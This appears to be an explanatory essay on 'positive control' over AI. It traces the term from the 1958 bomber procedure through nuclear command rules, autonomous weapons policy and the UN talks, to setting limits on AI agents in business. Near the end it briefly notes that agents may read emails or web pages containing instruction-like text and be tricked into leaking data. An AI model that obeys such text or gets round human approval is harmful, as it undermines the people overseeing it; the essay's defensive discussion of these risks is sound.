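# Positive control over advanced AI: what it means and how institutions could put it into practice

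## What positive control means and where the term comes from

Positive control is a military term for an arrangement in which a consequential action goes ahead only if an authorised person orders it. In 1958 the United States gave this name to a procedure for nuclear bombers, and the term also has technical meanings in nuclear command and airspace management. People now apply it loosely to artificial intelligence, generally to mean that a human decides whether something serious happens.

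Discussions of positive control over AI most often concern two kinds of system. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools or machines. For example, it might find a supplier, place an order and pay the invoice. A decision-support system recommends targets, actions or assessments and leaves the formal decision to a person. The worry about agents is that they will do something nobody ordered. When a decision-support system is used, a person always gives the order, at least formally, but may not have had any real basis for refusing. The military history is relevant to both worries because the designers of the bomber procedure had to decide which step needed an order and what would happen if the order never arrived.

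### The "Fail Safe" procedure of 1958

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated America's nuclear bombers, feared that a war would open with a surprise attack on its airfields. According to *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official SAC history, in October 1957 SAC began keeping bombers on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. It aimed to hold a third of its aircraft at that readiness. However, a fast take-off was little use without a fast decision, and the warning radars were unreliable. A commander who waited for certainty might lose the bombers, but sending them to attack on the first radar report might start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

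The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958), a top-secret paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes its solution, called "Fail Safe". The scheme separated taking off from attacking. Bombers would take off on warning and fly along their war-plan route. At a set point they would turn for home unless they had received the "go" word. Crews learned this rule before the flight, so they needed no message to turn back. In tests over the preceding months the "go" word had reached 95% of the mission aircraft, and the Air Force expected to approach 100% as its communications improved. The Chief of Staff added that on 1 March 1958 he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically, under these rules, in a defence emergency.

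The memorandum, CSAFM-72-58, dates from 10 March 1958 according to a State Department list of documents. One online transcription of the U.S. Air Force (1958) text is dated 1956, which cannot be right because the text refers to the instruction of 1 March 1958.

The name changed that spring. In April, while Washington was working out its position on Soviet complaints about the "Fail Safe" concept, Under Secretary of State Christian Herter noted that the concept had been public since November 1957 (*Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*). By late May, a National Security Council record described the procedure as "formerly known as 'Fail Safe' and now christened 'Positive Control'". The reason for the change is unclear, but the new name remained in use. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975)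 refers to a "positive control" system for aircraft already in the air.

To see what the "go" rule achieves, suppose that 100 bombers are airborne and that, in line with the 95% figure, any message from headquarters fails to reach 5 of them. The obvious alternative is a recall rule, under which crews carry on to their targets unless they hear an order to come back.

| Rule for the crews | The attack is real and commanders want a strike | The alarm is false and commanders want no strike |
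|---|---|---|
| Attack only on a "go" | 95 attack, 5 turn back in error | 100 turn back |
| Attack unless a recall arrives | 100 attack | 95 turn back, 5 attack in error |

Both rules use the same radios and lose the same number of messages. Under the "go" rule, the United States loses part of its retaliation when messages are lost. Under the recall rule, the lost messages mean that five nuclear bombers continue to their targets over a false alarm.

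A little algebra shows how far the preference for the "go" rule depends on the quality of the radios. Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is false, $p$ the chance that a message misses a given aircraft, and $N$ the number of aircraft. On average the "go" rule produces $(1-q)pN$ mistaken returns and the recall rule produces $qpN$ mistaken attacks. If each mistaken attack costs $C_a$ and each mistaken return costs $C_r$, the "go" rule does less expected harm whenever

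$$\frac{C_a}{C_r} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The choice between the rules doesn't depend on the failure rate $p$, so better radios reduce the harm under either rule but give no reason to switch. If one alarm in ten is false, the "go" rule is better only when a mistaken attack is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken return, and for nuclear weapons it is surely far worse than that. For a late delivery or a delayed payment, the other rule could easily be better.

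This calculation assumes that messages fail at a steady average rate, so the 95% is best read as a peacetime result. In a war, messages would probably fail together. If an attack destroyed the transmitter, the whole force would fly home under the "go" rule but attack under the recall rule. SAC had reason to worry about its communications even in peacetime. In an exercise in August 1957, Wainstein and colleagues report, messages backed up in Japan and the Middle East. Air Force headquarters also repeatedly refused SAC its own high-frequency radio system, which its controllers would have used to send "go" instructions and recalls. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, liked to remark that "without communications, all I command is my desk", according to the Strategic Air Command history.

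The Chief of Staff overstated the safety of "Fail Safe" when he claimed in the memorandum that launching under it would put retaliatory power in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. The table omits the case of a crew mistaking a garbled or forged message for a genuine "go", and the scheme's safety depends on crews being able to tell a valid order from an invalid one. The other side might also misread the flights. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles conceded to the National Security Council that each country would have some intelligence of the other's operations before any aircraft reached the warning radars. He called this "a certain risk" and judged it acceptable.

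Time was the other weak point. President Eisenhower had asked in April whether bombers that reached the turning point without orders could circle for a while, so that a late "go" might still reach them. The Joint Chiefs agreed that this was desirable, but the war plans already sent each aircraft to its maximum range with minimum fuel in reserve. Only a small percentage of the force could wait unless the winds were extremely favourable. Fuel therefore set the deadline for the President's decision, and improving the chain of command could not extend it.

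The Air Force acknowledged in the same memorandum that it would not want to launch missiles on an uncertain warning, because nobody could turn them back. The point of no return is the moment after which halting an action no longer prevents its main consequences. A bomber reached it well into the flight, while a missile reached it at launch. The same requirement for a human order therefore gives much more protection with bombers, because the people in charge can let the action begin and keep gathering information.

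The procedure also loosened control in one respect, by letting the Air Force delegate the decision to launch. The Chief of Staff had listed SAC's lack of authority to launch the alert force as one weakness. Once crews would turn back by default, he felt able to make the launch automatic in an emergency and require a higher order only for the strike.

### Three technical senses

Officials were already using the new term in more than one sense in 1958. The *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (July 1958) uses it for the "go" rule, under which bombers on practice launches follow "positive control" procedures and return home at or before a predetermined point. A few charts later, the briefing describes B-52s on airborne alert as "always" under positive control through code and special radio. Each of these aircraft could reach Soviet targets for about 18 hours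 of a 20-hour flight. Here the term means a standing link between headquarters and the aircraft, so control depends on the link working.

The term's meaning has shifted further in nuclear command. Peter Feaver (2017), a political scientist who studies the subject, told a US Senate committee that an "always/never dilemma" is central to the system. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, summarises the dilemma as a requirement that weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Writers on nuclear command commonly call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The two are in tension because a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching a weapon can also delay an officer who is following a legitimate order.

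The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, published in March 2026, uses the term in its narrow sense, defining positive control as the assurance "that nuclear weapons always can be used". It examines a testing instruction from US Strategic Command, the current headquarters for American nuclear forces. Under that instruction, the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency message and carry out every action needed to commit a weapon. This estimate is a more demanding successor to the 95% figure, because in 1958 the Air Force reported only whether the message got through.

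Official usage is less clear-cut. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* explains the stock phrase "safe, secure, and under positive control" as a whole, to mean that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. On that reading, positive control may well cover both halves of Feaver's dilemma.

In this vocabulary, the 1958 procedure looks misnamed. Its chief merit was that no bomber would attack without an order, which nuclear writers would now call negative control. They would apply "positive" to the 95% chance that an order to attack would be carried out. Someone who promises that an AI-enabled weapon will remain "under positive control" might therefore mean either that it will not fire without an order or that it will reliably fire when it gets one. These two guarantees require quite different engineering.

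The third setting is air traffic, where the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021) describes positive control as a method in which controllers identify aircraft, track them and direct them by radio. Controllers must locate every user of the airspace in real time and stay in continuous communication. The alternative, procedural control, relies on orders and procedures agreed and published beforehand, such as assigning one user a block of airspace for a set period. Controllers don't have to direct each aircraft as it flies, though they may add instructions when communications allow.

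Under the doctrine, planners choose between positive control and standing procedures by weighing risk against resources. Full positive control carries the least risk but requires a lot of radar, radios and staff. The U.S. Air Force therefore advises planners to establish it where the commander will tolerate the least risk or where the need for efficiency is greatest. Standing procedures cover the remaining areas and serve as the backup if positive control fails. Procedures also scale better. In the campaign in Iraq and Syria, the Air Force kept drones apart from other traffic by assigning them to squares on a grid, which let it fit significantly more users into a confined space.

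In air traffic terms, the bomber scheme combined positive and procedural control. Crews needed a positive order to attack, but they turned back under a procedural rule they had learned on the ground. Most workable schemes for AI will probably be similar mixtures, requiring a person's order for a few actions and setting fixed limits on the others.

### Oversight, loops and meaningful human control

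People discussing AI rarely use the military vocabulary precisely. They refer instead to oversight, humans in or on the loop, and meaningful human control. These terms overlap with positive control but do not mean the same thing.

The distinction between control and oversight is the most useful of these. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulators for using the two words interchangeably, and distinguish them by timing and level. In their account, control is operational, and people or mechanisms apply it before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They draw on research about company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action"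 and oversight as watching what others do.

In their example of an alarm, software flags odd behaviour to a human supervisor. This is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the supervisor can then intervene. An organisation can have excellent logs, audits and alerts and still have no control in this sense.

The boundary between control and oversight is less firm than the definitions suggest, as Manheim and Homewood admit. Suppose a human inspector at the end of an automated factory line rejects bad products. An analyst can treat the inspector as oversight of the line, or treat both as one system and count the inspector as part of its control. The practical question is whether the inspector can stop a faulty item before it ships. That test applies to AI better than either label does. From here on, "oversight" means watching, reviewing or auditing a system, with or without the power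 to stop it.

Control in Manheim and Homewood's sense is also broader than positive control, because it does not require a person to be involved when the system acts. They cite automated fuel-injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build strict limits into the machine. A spending cap that a bank's software enforces on an AI agent would be similar, and both are procedural control in the airspace sense.

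Such limits can replace human supervision only if the designer formally describes all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must hold. Engineers can do that for a pump, but Manheim and Homewood think it is currently impossible for an AI agent with broad tasks in a changing setting. Where the limits are incomplete, they see a need for some continuing human judgement. But people are slow, and having them approve every action is expensive. Much of the difficulty of controlling AI agents comes from being unable either to specify every limit in advance or to supervise every action.

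The usual phrase for that continuing judgement is a human "in the loop", meaning that the system waits for a person before it acts. A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. These correspond closely to the two rows of the table above. If the person is asleep, overloaded or cut off, a system with a human in the loop does not act, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Supervision from on the loop may still be sensible when delay is dangerous or mistakes are easy to undo, but it is a recall rule, and anyone adopting it should expect some recalls to fail.

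Putting a person in the loop does not by itself guarantee much control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which someone's job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, and which nobody designed to respect that person's judgement. The approval is a formality, but it satisfies the "go" rule because nothing happens without it. Merely requiring a human order is therefore too weak a definition of positive control for AI.

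Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debates on autonomous weapons, refers to human involvement that is informed, timely and able to change the outcome. It concerns the quality of a person's part in a decision, whereas positive control concerns whether the action can happen without that person. Either can exist without the other. An officer who approves a strike from a list every few seconds is giving orders without meaningful control. A commander who confines a weapon to a small area for ten minutes and can still abort may have a good deal of meaningful control without ordering each shot.

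### A working definition for AI

For AI there appears to be no authoritative definition of positive control. The following one is a synthesis of the military senses and the AI literature, and no government or standards body has adopted it. *An AI system is under positive control with respect to a consequential action if the action needs a valid order from an identifiable, authorised person; if that person has the information and the time to refuse; if that person can halt the action before the point of no return; and if a record ties the action to that person.*

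The idea of a valid order comes directly from the "go" word, as does the problem of authenticating one. An AI agent takes in emails, web pages and messages from other software, any of which may contain text that looks like an instruction. The system has to determine whether an apparent order really came from the person in charge, as a bomber crew had to.

Human approval is mere box-ticking when the person lacks the information or time needed to refuse. These conditions matter most in decision-support systems, where the software has usually shaped what the person knows. An analyst who sees a recommended target and a confidence score, without the underlying evidence, can reject the recommendation but has little basis for doing so.

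People have to be able to halt the action in practice, and how much time they have depends on the action. Stopping a draft contract can wait for weeks, but a bank transfer may be irrecoverable soon after it clears. An action like the missile launch has no interval between starting and finishing, so a stop button doesn't help and all the protection has to come before the order.

The 1958 memorandum has no counterpart to the record. The record is kept so that someone can be held answerable for an action, which matters more when the action passes through a developer, a deploying organisation, a user and the software itself before it takes effect. It identifies the decision owner, the person who had authority over the decision and must answer for it. It cannot show that the decision was good or that the person understood it.

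This definition leaves open what counts as one "action". Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to restock a warehouse, and the agent makes two hundred purchases that the manager never sees. If the action is the restocking, the manager ordered it, but if each purchase is an action, the manager delegated them. Delegating means giving the system standing permission to act within stated limits without approval of each step. It is a form of procedural control, and it may be reasonable for small purchases. SAC's planners faced the same choice when they let the take-off go ahead automatically but required an order for the attack. An organisation that claims positive control over an AI system should be able to name the steps at which the system stops and waits for a person, and explain why the steps in between can safely go ahead without one.

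## Requiring a human order before force is used

Governments have thought hardest about which steps must wait for a person when planning the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, an order to use them passes from the President through a command centre to the crews, and planners added each check along the way to prevent a particular failure. Several governments have promised that AI will not give the order itself. That promise is fairly easy to keep, since AI is much more likely to influence the warnings and options a president sees before deciding. For conventional weapons, governments have not even agreed how close to the attack the human order has to come.

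### The steps in a nuclear order

Only the President can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. Nobody else holds a formal veto, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, part of the historical research project The President and the Bomb. That includes the Secretary of Defense, whose agreement many people believe is required. An officer might defy the order but has no authority to cancel it. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 decision making individual versus group process* finds the same concentration of authority in practically every nuclear-armed state.

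In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair saw this concentration of authority in the president as a virtue because it takes the decision out of military hands. But Blair, a former missile launch officer, also wanted major changes to restrain a president who tried to start a nuclear war without apparent cause, and to protect a president from pressure to retaliate hastily.

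Once the President has decided, officers at the Pentagon's command centre must confirm that they are talking to the President. They issue a challenge, and the President answers with a code from a card. The command centre then sends the forces a short coded message, which each crew compares with sealed codes in its safe. Two crew members must agree that the message is genuine, and in a missile launch centre two officers must turn their keys together. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally hold.

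| Step | Failure it prevents | Cost in readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the President may order use | A commander starts a nuclear war on his own judgement | An enemy who kills or isolates one person may delay the response |
| Codes authenticate the President and the message | An impostor or a garbled transmission sets off a launch | A lost card or a damaged message stops a genuine order |
| Two people must act together | One disturbed or mistaken officer launches | Either officer can block a valid order by refusing or being absent |
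| A coded lock secures the weapon | Thieves, or a crew acting without orders, arm it | The unlocking code is one more thing that has to get through |

A government can recover some of the readiness lost at the first step by authorising other people in advance. Feaver told Congress in 2017 that this might thwart an enemy's plans for a first strike, but would raise the risk that someone unauthorised or confused in battle would use the weapons.

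To see the effect of the two-person rule, suppose, for illustration, that one officer in a thousand would launch without an order if he could, and that one in a hundred would fail to carry out a real order. Requiring two officers cuts the chance of an unordered launch from one in a thousand to one in a million, but raises the chance that a valid order fails from 1% to about 2%. That is a worthwhile tradeoff, but it depends on the two officers failing independently. A well-forged message would deceive both of them, and the second officer would then add very little protection.

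None of these steps tests whether the President has a good reason for the order. A crew can confirm that the message is genuine, but it cannot check whether the incoming missiles that prompted the order exist.

### The rules on AI and the nuclear order

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) quotes the Chinese account, in which the two leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control, instead of AI" over that decision. The statement is not binding. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, welcomes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) but thinks a formal international agreement is unlikely in the near term.

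The two presidents gave up little that anyone wanted. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, and Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal decision procedures. The statement may still have some value as a reference point if a future government is tempted to give AI such a role.

Congress put a related rule into law the following month, in Section 1638 of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), the defence authorisation act for 2025. The act took effect as Public Law 118-159 on 23 December 2024. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. Under the section, it is US policy that AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It then lists three ways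 in which they might do so:

- through the functioning of weapons systems;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities;
- through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

These match the steps above quite well. The first presumably covers the locks, the second covers authentication, and the third covers the officers who carry out the order. But "execution" begins after the President has decided. The section has no requirement about what information the President had when deciding, or which machine produced it.

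Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) equates the statutory policy with the one Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima. The two overlap, but the Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the statute's phrase about human action covers carrying out that decision.

Section 1638 is also weak as law. It is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", with no penalty and no duty to report. Its opening part recommends some uses of AI, including to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

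Congress has since considered a firmer rule. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons and leave the decision with the President, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version in its defence bill for 2027. Slotkin's office describes that version as ensuring that a human is "on the switch" for a nuclear launch (*Slotkin statement on voting no in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026).

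The Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, and the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The committee's wording has no legal force unless both chambers agree on a text and the President signs it.

Some earlier pledges cover more than the order. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the analysis of a radar warning. Britain and France joined the United States that year in a similar pledge to maintain human control, although their joint paper does not mention AI. Britain's defence AI strategy, also from 2022, addresses AI in nuclear systems but uses the vaguer phrase "human political control". Shanahan notes that the first draft of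 an American-led declaration on military AI also covered "informing", but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### When AI shapes the decision

The main objection to relying on a human order is that a person may give it based entirely on machine output. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision, which meets the usual promise of a human in the loop, but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes the leader even less likely to refuse.

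False warnings have happened without AI. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, and the system reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains exactly what a real attack would produce. This argument applies to a model that receives data after the point where the false data entered, but a model reading directly from the radars would presumably have detected no attack. It still shows why someone needs to be able to check evidence outside the data the model receives.

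In 1983, a partly automated Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)).

Even a very accurate warning system can mislead a president, because real attacks are so rare. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack on a given night, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a quiet night. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

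$$\frac{ad}{ad+(1-a)f}$$

Suppose that in a tense period $a$ is 1 in 10,000, $d$ is 99% and $f$ is 1 in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is about 9%. A president who has heard that the system is right 99.9% of the time when there is no attack could easily assume that the attack is almost certainly real. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also sounds the alarm, the probability rises to about 99%. But if one AI model interprets both sets of sensors, a single mistake in the model can set off both alarms, just as one forged message can fool two officers, and the second alarm may add almost no evidence.

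Nobody could estimate these rates for a real system with much confidence. Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a model, and the same shortage makes it hard to test one.

Shanahan is more worried about AI output that reaches the President indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. A language model might make an error when summarising intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and an analyst might then repeat that error in a nuclear assessment. Decision-makers might not know that AI had shaped their understanding of events. An adversary could also mislead them with faked audio or video of political leaders.

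AI could also lengthen or shorten the time available. Su and colleagues accept that faster processing might give leaders longer to respond. But if AI helped an enemy find a government's submarines and mobile missile launchers, that government might feel pressure to fire before it lost them. Lin adds that the danger depends on a country's forces. Missiles in fixed silos create a reason to launch on warning, before the attacking weapons land, while a country without them could wait. Similarly, the President's deadline in 1958 depended on the bombers' fuel.

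People can exaggerate what AI changes here. Presidents have relied on computers for warning for decades, and a person caused the 1979 alarm. Shanahan allows that some individual effects may differ little from those before AI, but he worries that several small errors will combine. That concern seems right, although it makes the risk hard to measure and therefore hard to weigh against the benefits of better detection.

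Lin, Shanahan and Su and colleagues would restrict different inputs. Lin proposes that each government limit its own uses, because inspectors could not tell what code a rival's computers were running. He considers a use less risky if:

- mistakes would cost little;
- a similar commercial use exists;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a clear truth;
- the rest of the system works without it;
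- they have some way to limit the worst consequences of failure.

AI that predicts when parts will wear out does well on Lin's tests. He is also fairly comfortable with AI that helps select targets in advance, when staff can check its work. He sees more risk in using AI to select targets in real time, judge an adversary's intentions or recommend courses of action. An AI that combined all the warning data and advised a president within minutes would appear to fail most of his tests.

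Shanahan wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He considers current language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis on which a nuclear decision might depend. He would allow AI agents near nuclear command only under strict limits, if at all. For ordinary weapons, sensors and networks, he wants detailed studies first, then prohibitions where the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous. He has few objections to AI in warhead design or weapon safety.

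Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control, but each country understands control differently, and states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. They suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, decide how oversight should work for each nuclear function, and support this with safety standards and reliability testing. Any restrictions would therefore depend on what those states could agree on.

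Disclosure is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, but it would help least in an emergency. Shanahan acknowledges that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. A president who learns with minutes left that a model produced the warning can do little with that fact without another source. The better protection is to arrange beforehand at least one warning source that does not depend on the same model.

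### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

With conventional weapons, the human order can come well before the attack. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The only human order was to switch the weapon on. Whether this counts as positive control depends on whether a human must order each strike or only the activation.

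The Pentagon's main policy on this is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous* quotes. It doesn't require a person to approve every target. A commander might exercise judgment through procedural control, by giving an initial order that sets the area, the period and the type of target, and then letting the weapon operate.

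Before a programme starts developing an autonomous weapon, senior Pentagon officials must review it, and they review it again before troops receive it. The 2023 version exempts several kinds of system from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, where the targets are objects such as missiles;
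- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles already on operations;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The research institute LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for 2026.

The Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, shows why the Pentagon wants flexibility. In some modes it indicates a target and waits for a person to authorise firing, but the crew can also enable automatic modes. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so the crew could lose the ship if someone had to approve every shot. A single standard for all weapons would have to either be very loose or ban some useful defences.

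Supporters of a firmer standard object that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. An official could decide that very little is appropriate for a weapon that spends hours searching a town for people to attack. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that these duties are hard to meet when nobody can predict or limit a weapon's effects. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on weapons that target people and on any weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest.

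A standard of meaningful human control would not necessarily prohibit the Phalanx. Its targets are easy to define, it protects a small area, and the crew can switch it off. The standard would have more effect on weapons that search widely and for a long time, because conditions may change after the commander decides to use them. That seems a good reason to prefer the standard, provided governments specify limits on targets, area and duration. Without those limits, "meaningful" could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate". Lin sees some value even in the undefined phrases, because they make people ask what the human is supposed to do.

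The requirements above come from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum telling the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the revision.

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded within days by approving an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 policy into law. According to Small Wars Journal, the amendment would effectively override the memorandum if enacted. The policy would then be harder to undo, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but needs Congress to change a statute. The amendment would not ban autonomous weapons, because the 2023 policy permits them.

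*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Slotkin's office describes the same bill as giving a human "ultimate decision authority when deadly autonomous weapons are fired". The bill is much stricter than the directive if this means that a human must approve each shot, but it adds little if it means authority to deploy the weapon.

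### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

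Under the new mandate, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not settled the hardest question, its legal status.

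About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Russia was the most obstructive, and its procedural complaints forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

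Ukraine is fighting a war in which weapons with autonomous functions are already a concern. It was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This suggests that a country can depend on new military technology and still see some advantage in common limits.

More states support some kind of instrument than support quick binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC cited that vote when it regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end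 of 2026.

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime, but the convention has no specific rule on when a person must approve an attack. Some observers and former military officers think states should prepare for a separate process that does not need the consent of all 128 parties, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments used such a process to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably agree on one faster this way, but the large arms producers that resisted binding rules in Geneva could stay out.

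## Delegating economic tasks to AI within limits set in advance

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon gives one order and leaves the later choices to the machine. Companies do much the same when they let AI agents trade shares, buy supplies, write software or route deliveries. Each of these actions usually matters far less than a strike, but there are many more of them, and having a person approve every one would remove most of the benefit of delegating.

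If a purchasing agent proposes 400 orders a day and a manager needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes more than 13 hours a day. The company then has to hire a second person or accept that the manager will skim. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands to repair one fault, so a developer is unlikely to consider each one properly. A delivery agent that waits for permission to reroute a van may get it after the van is already stuck in traffic. Share-trading software can complete more than a thousand trades a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each one, even without checking it.

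Companies therefore turn to procedural control: they set limits in advance, and the agent refers only exceptions to a person. Whoever sets the limits knows less about any particular purchase than someone approving it at the time, but has more time to think. Procedural control works only if the limits are enforced and cover the harms that matter.

Good limits are harder to write for agents than for older software. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a 2026 submission to the US government, the Washington research institute CNAS explains that traditional programs execute fixed instructions, while agents choose their own actions. An organisation must therefore trust an agent's judgement as well as its reliability. Without better ways to establish that trust, CNAS expects companies either to be too cautious with agents or to press ahead until a serious breach forces a disruptive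 correction.

### One delegation from start to finish

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an AI agent to keep its workshop stocked with screws, glue and sandpaper. Before the agent starts, the purchasing manager, Anna Berg, writes down the terms. The table compares these terms with a power of attorney, the legal document by which one person authorises another to act for them.

| Part | Berg's terms for the agent | Counterpart in a power of attorney |
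|---|---|---|
| Owner | Anna Berg | The person who signs the document |
| Purpose | Keep two weeks' stock of workshop supplies | The affairs that the document covers |
| Permissions | Read stock levels and order from six approved suppliers | The acts the attorney may perform |
| Limits | $500 an order and $20,000 a month | Any ceiling or exclusion in the document |
| Return to a person | A new supplier, changed bank details or an order above $500 | Any duty to consult before acting |
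| Expiry | 31 December, unless Berg renews it | An end date, if the document has one |
| Revocation | Berg or her director can cancel at any time | Cancellation by the person who signed |
| Record | The payment system logs every order | Accounts that the attorney keeps |

The permissions are as narrow as the job allows. The agent cannot open the payroll files, so nobody can trick it into leaking them. The agent also needs a purpose, because buying three years' supply of sandpaper might satisfy every permission and still be foolish.

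In the second week a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed. The message may be genuine, but criminals send similar messages to divert payments. Berg's terms return the decision to her, so she phones the supplier. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, would also require a person's approval for a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or a payment that nobody can reverse. They work for a company that sells such a system, but the list is sensible. For agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds triggers based on what the agent knows, such as missing evidence or repeated observations that contradict each other.

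The agent can ask for approval but should not be able to grant it. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming system for agents in which the model can request a human decision, but only an approver that the application supplies can accept or reject the proposal.

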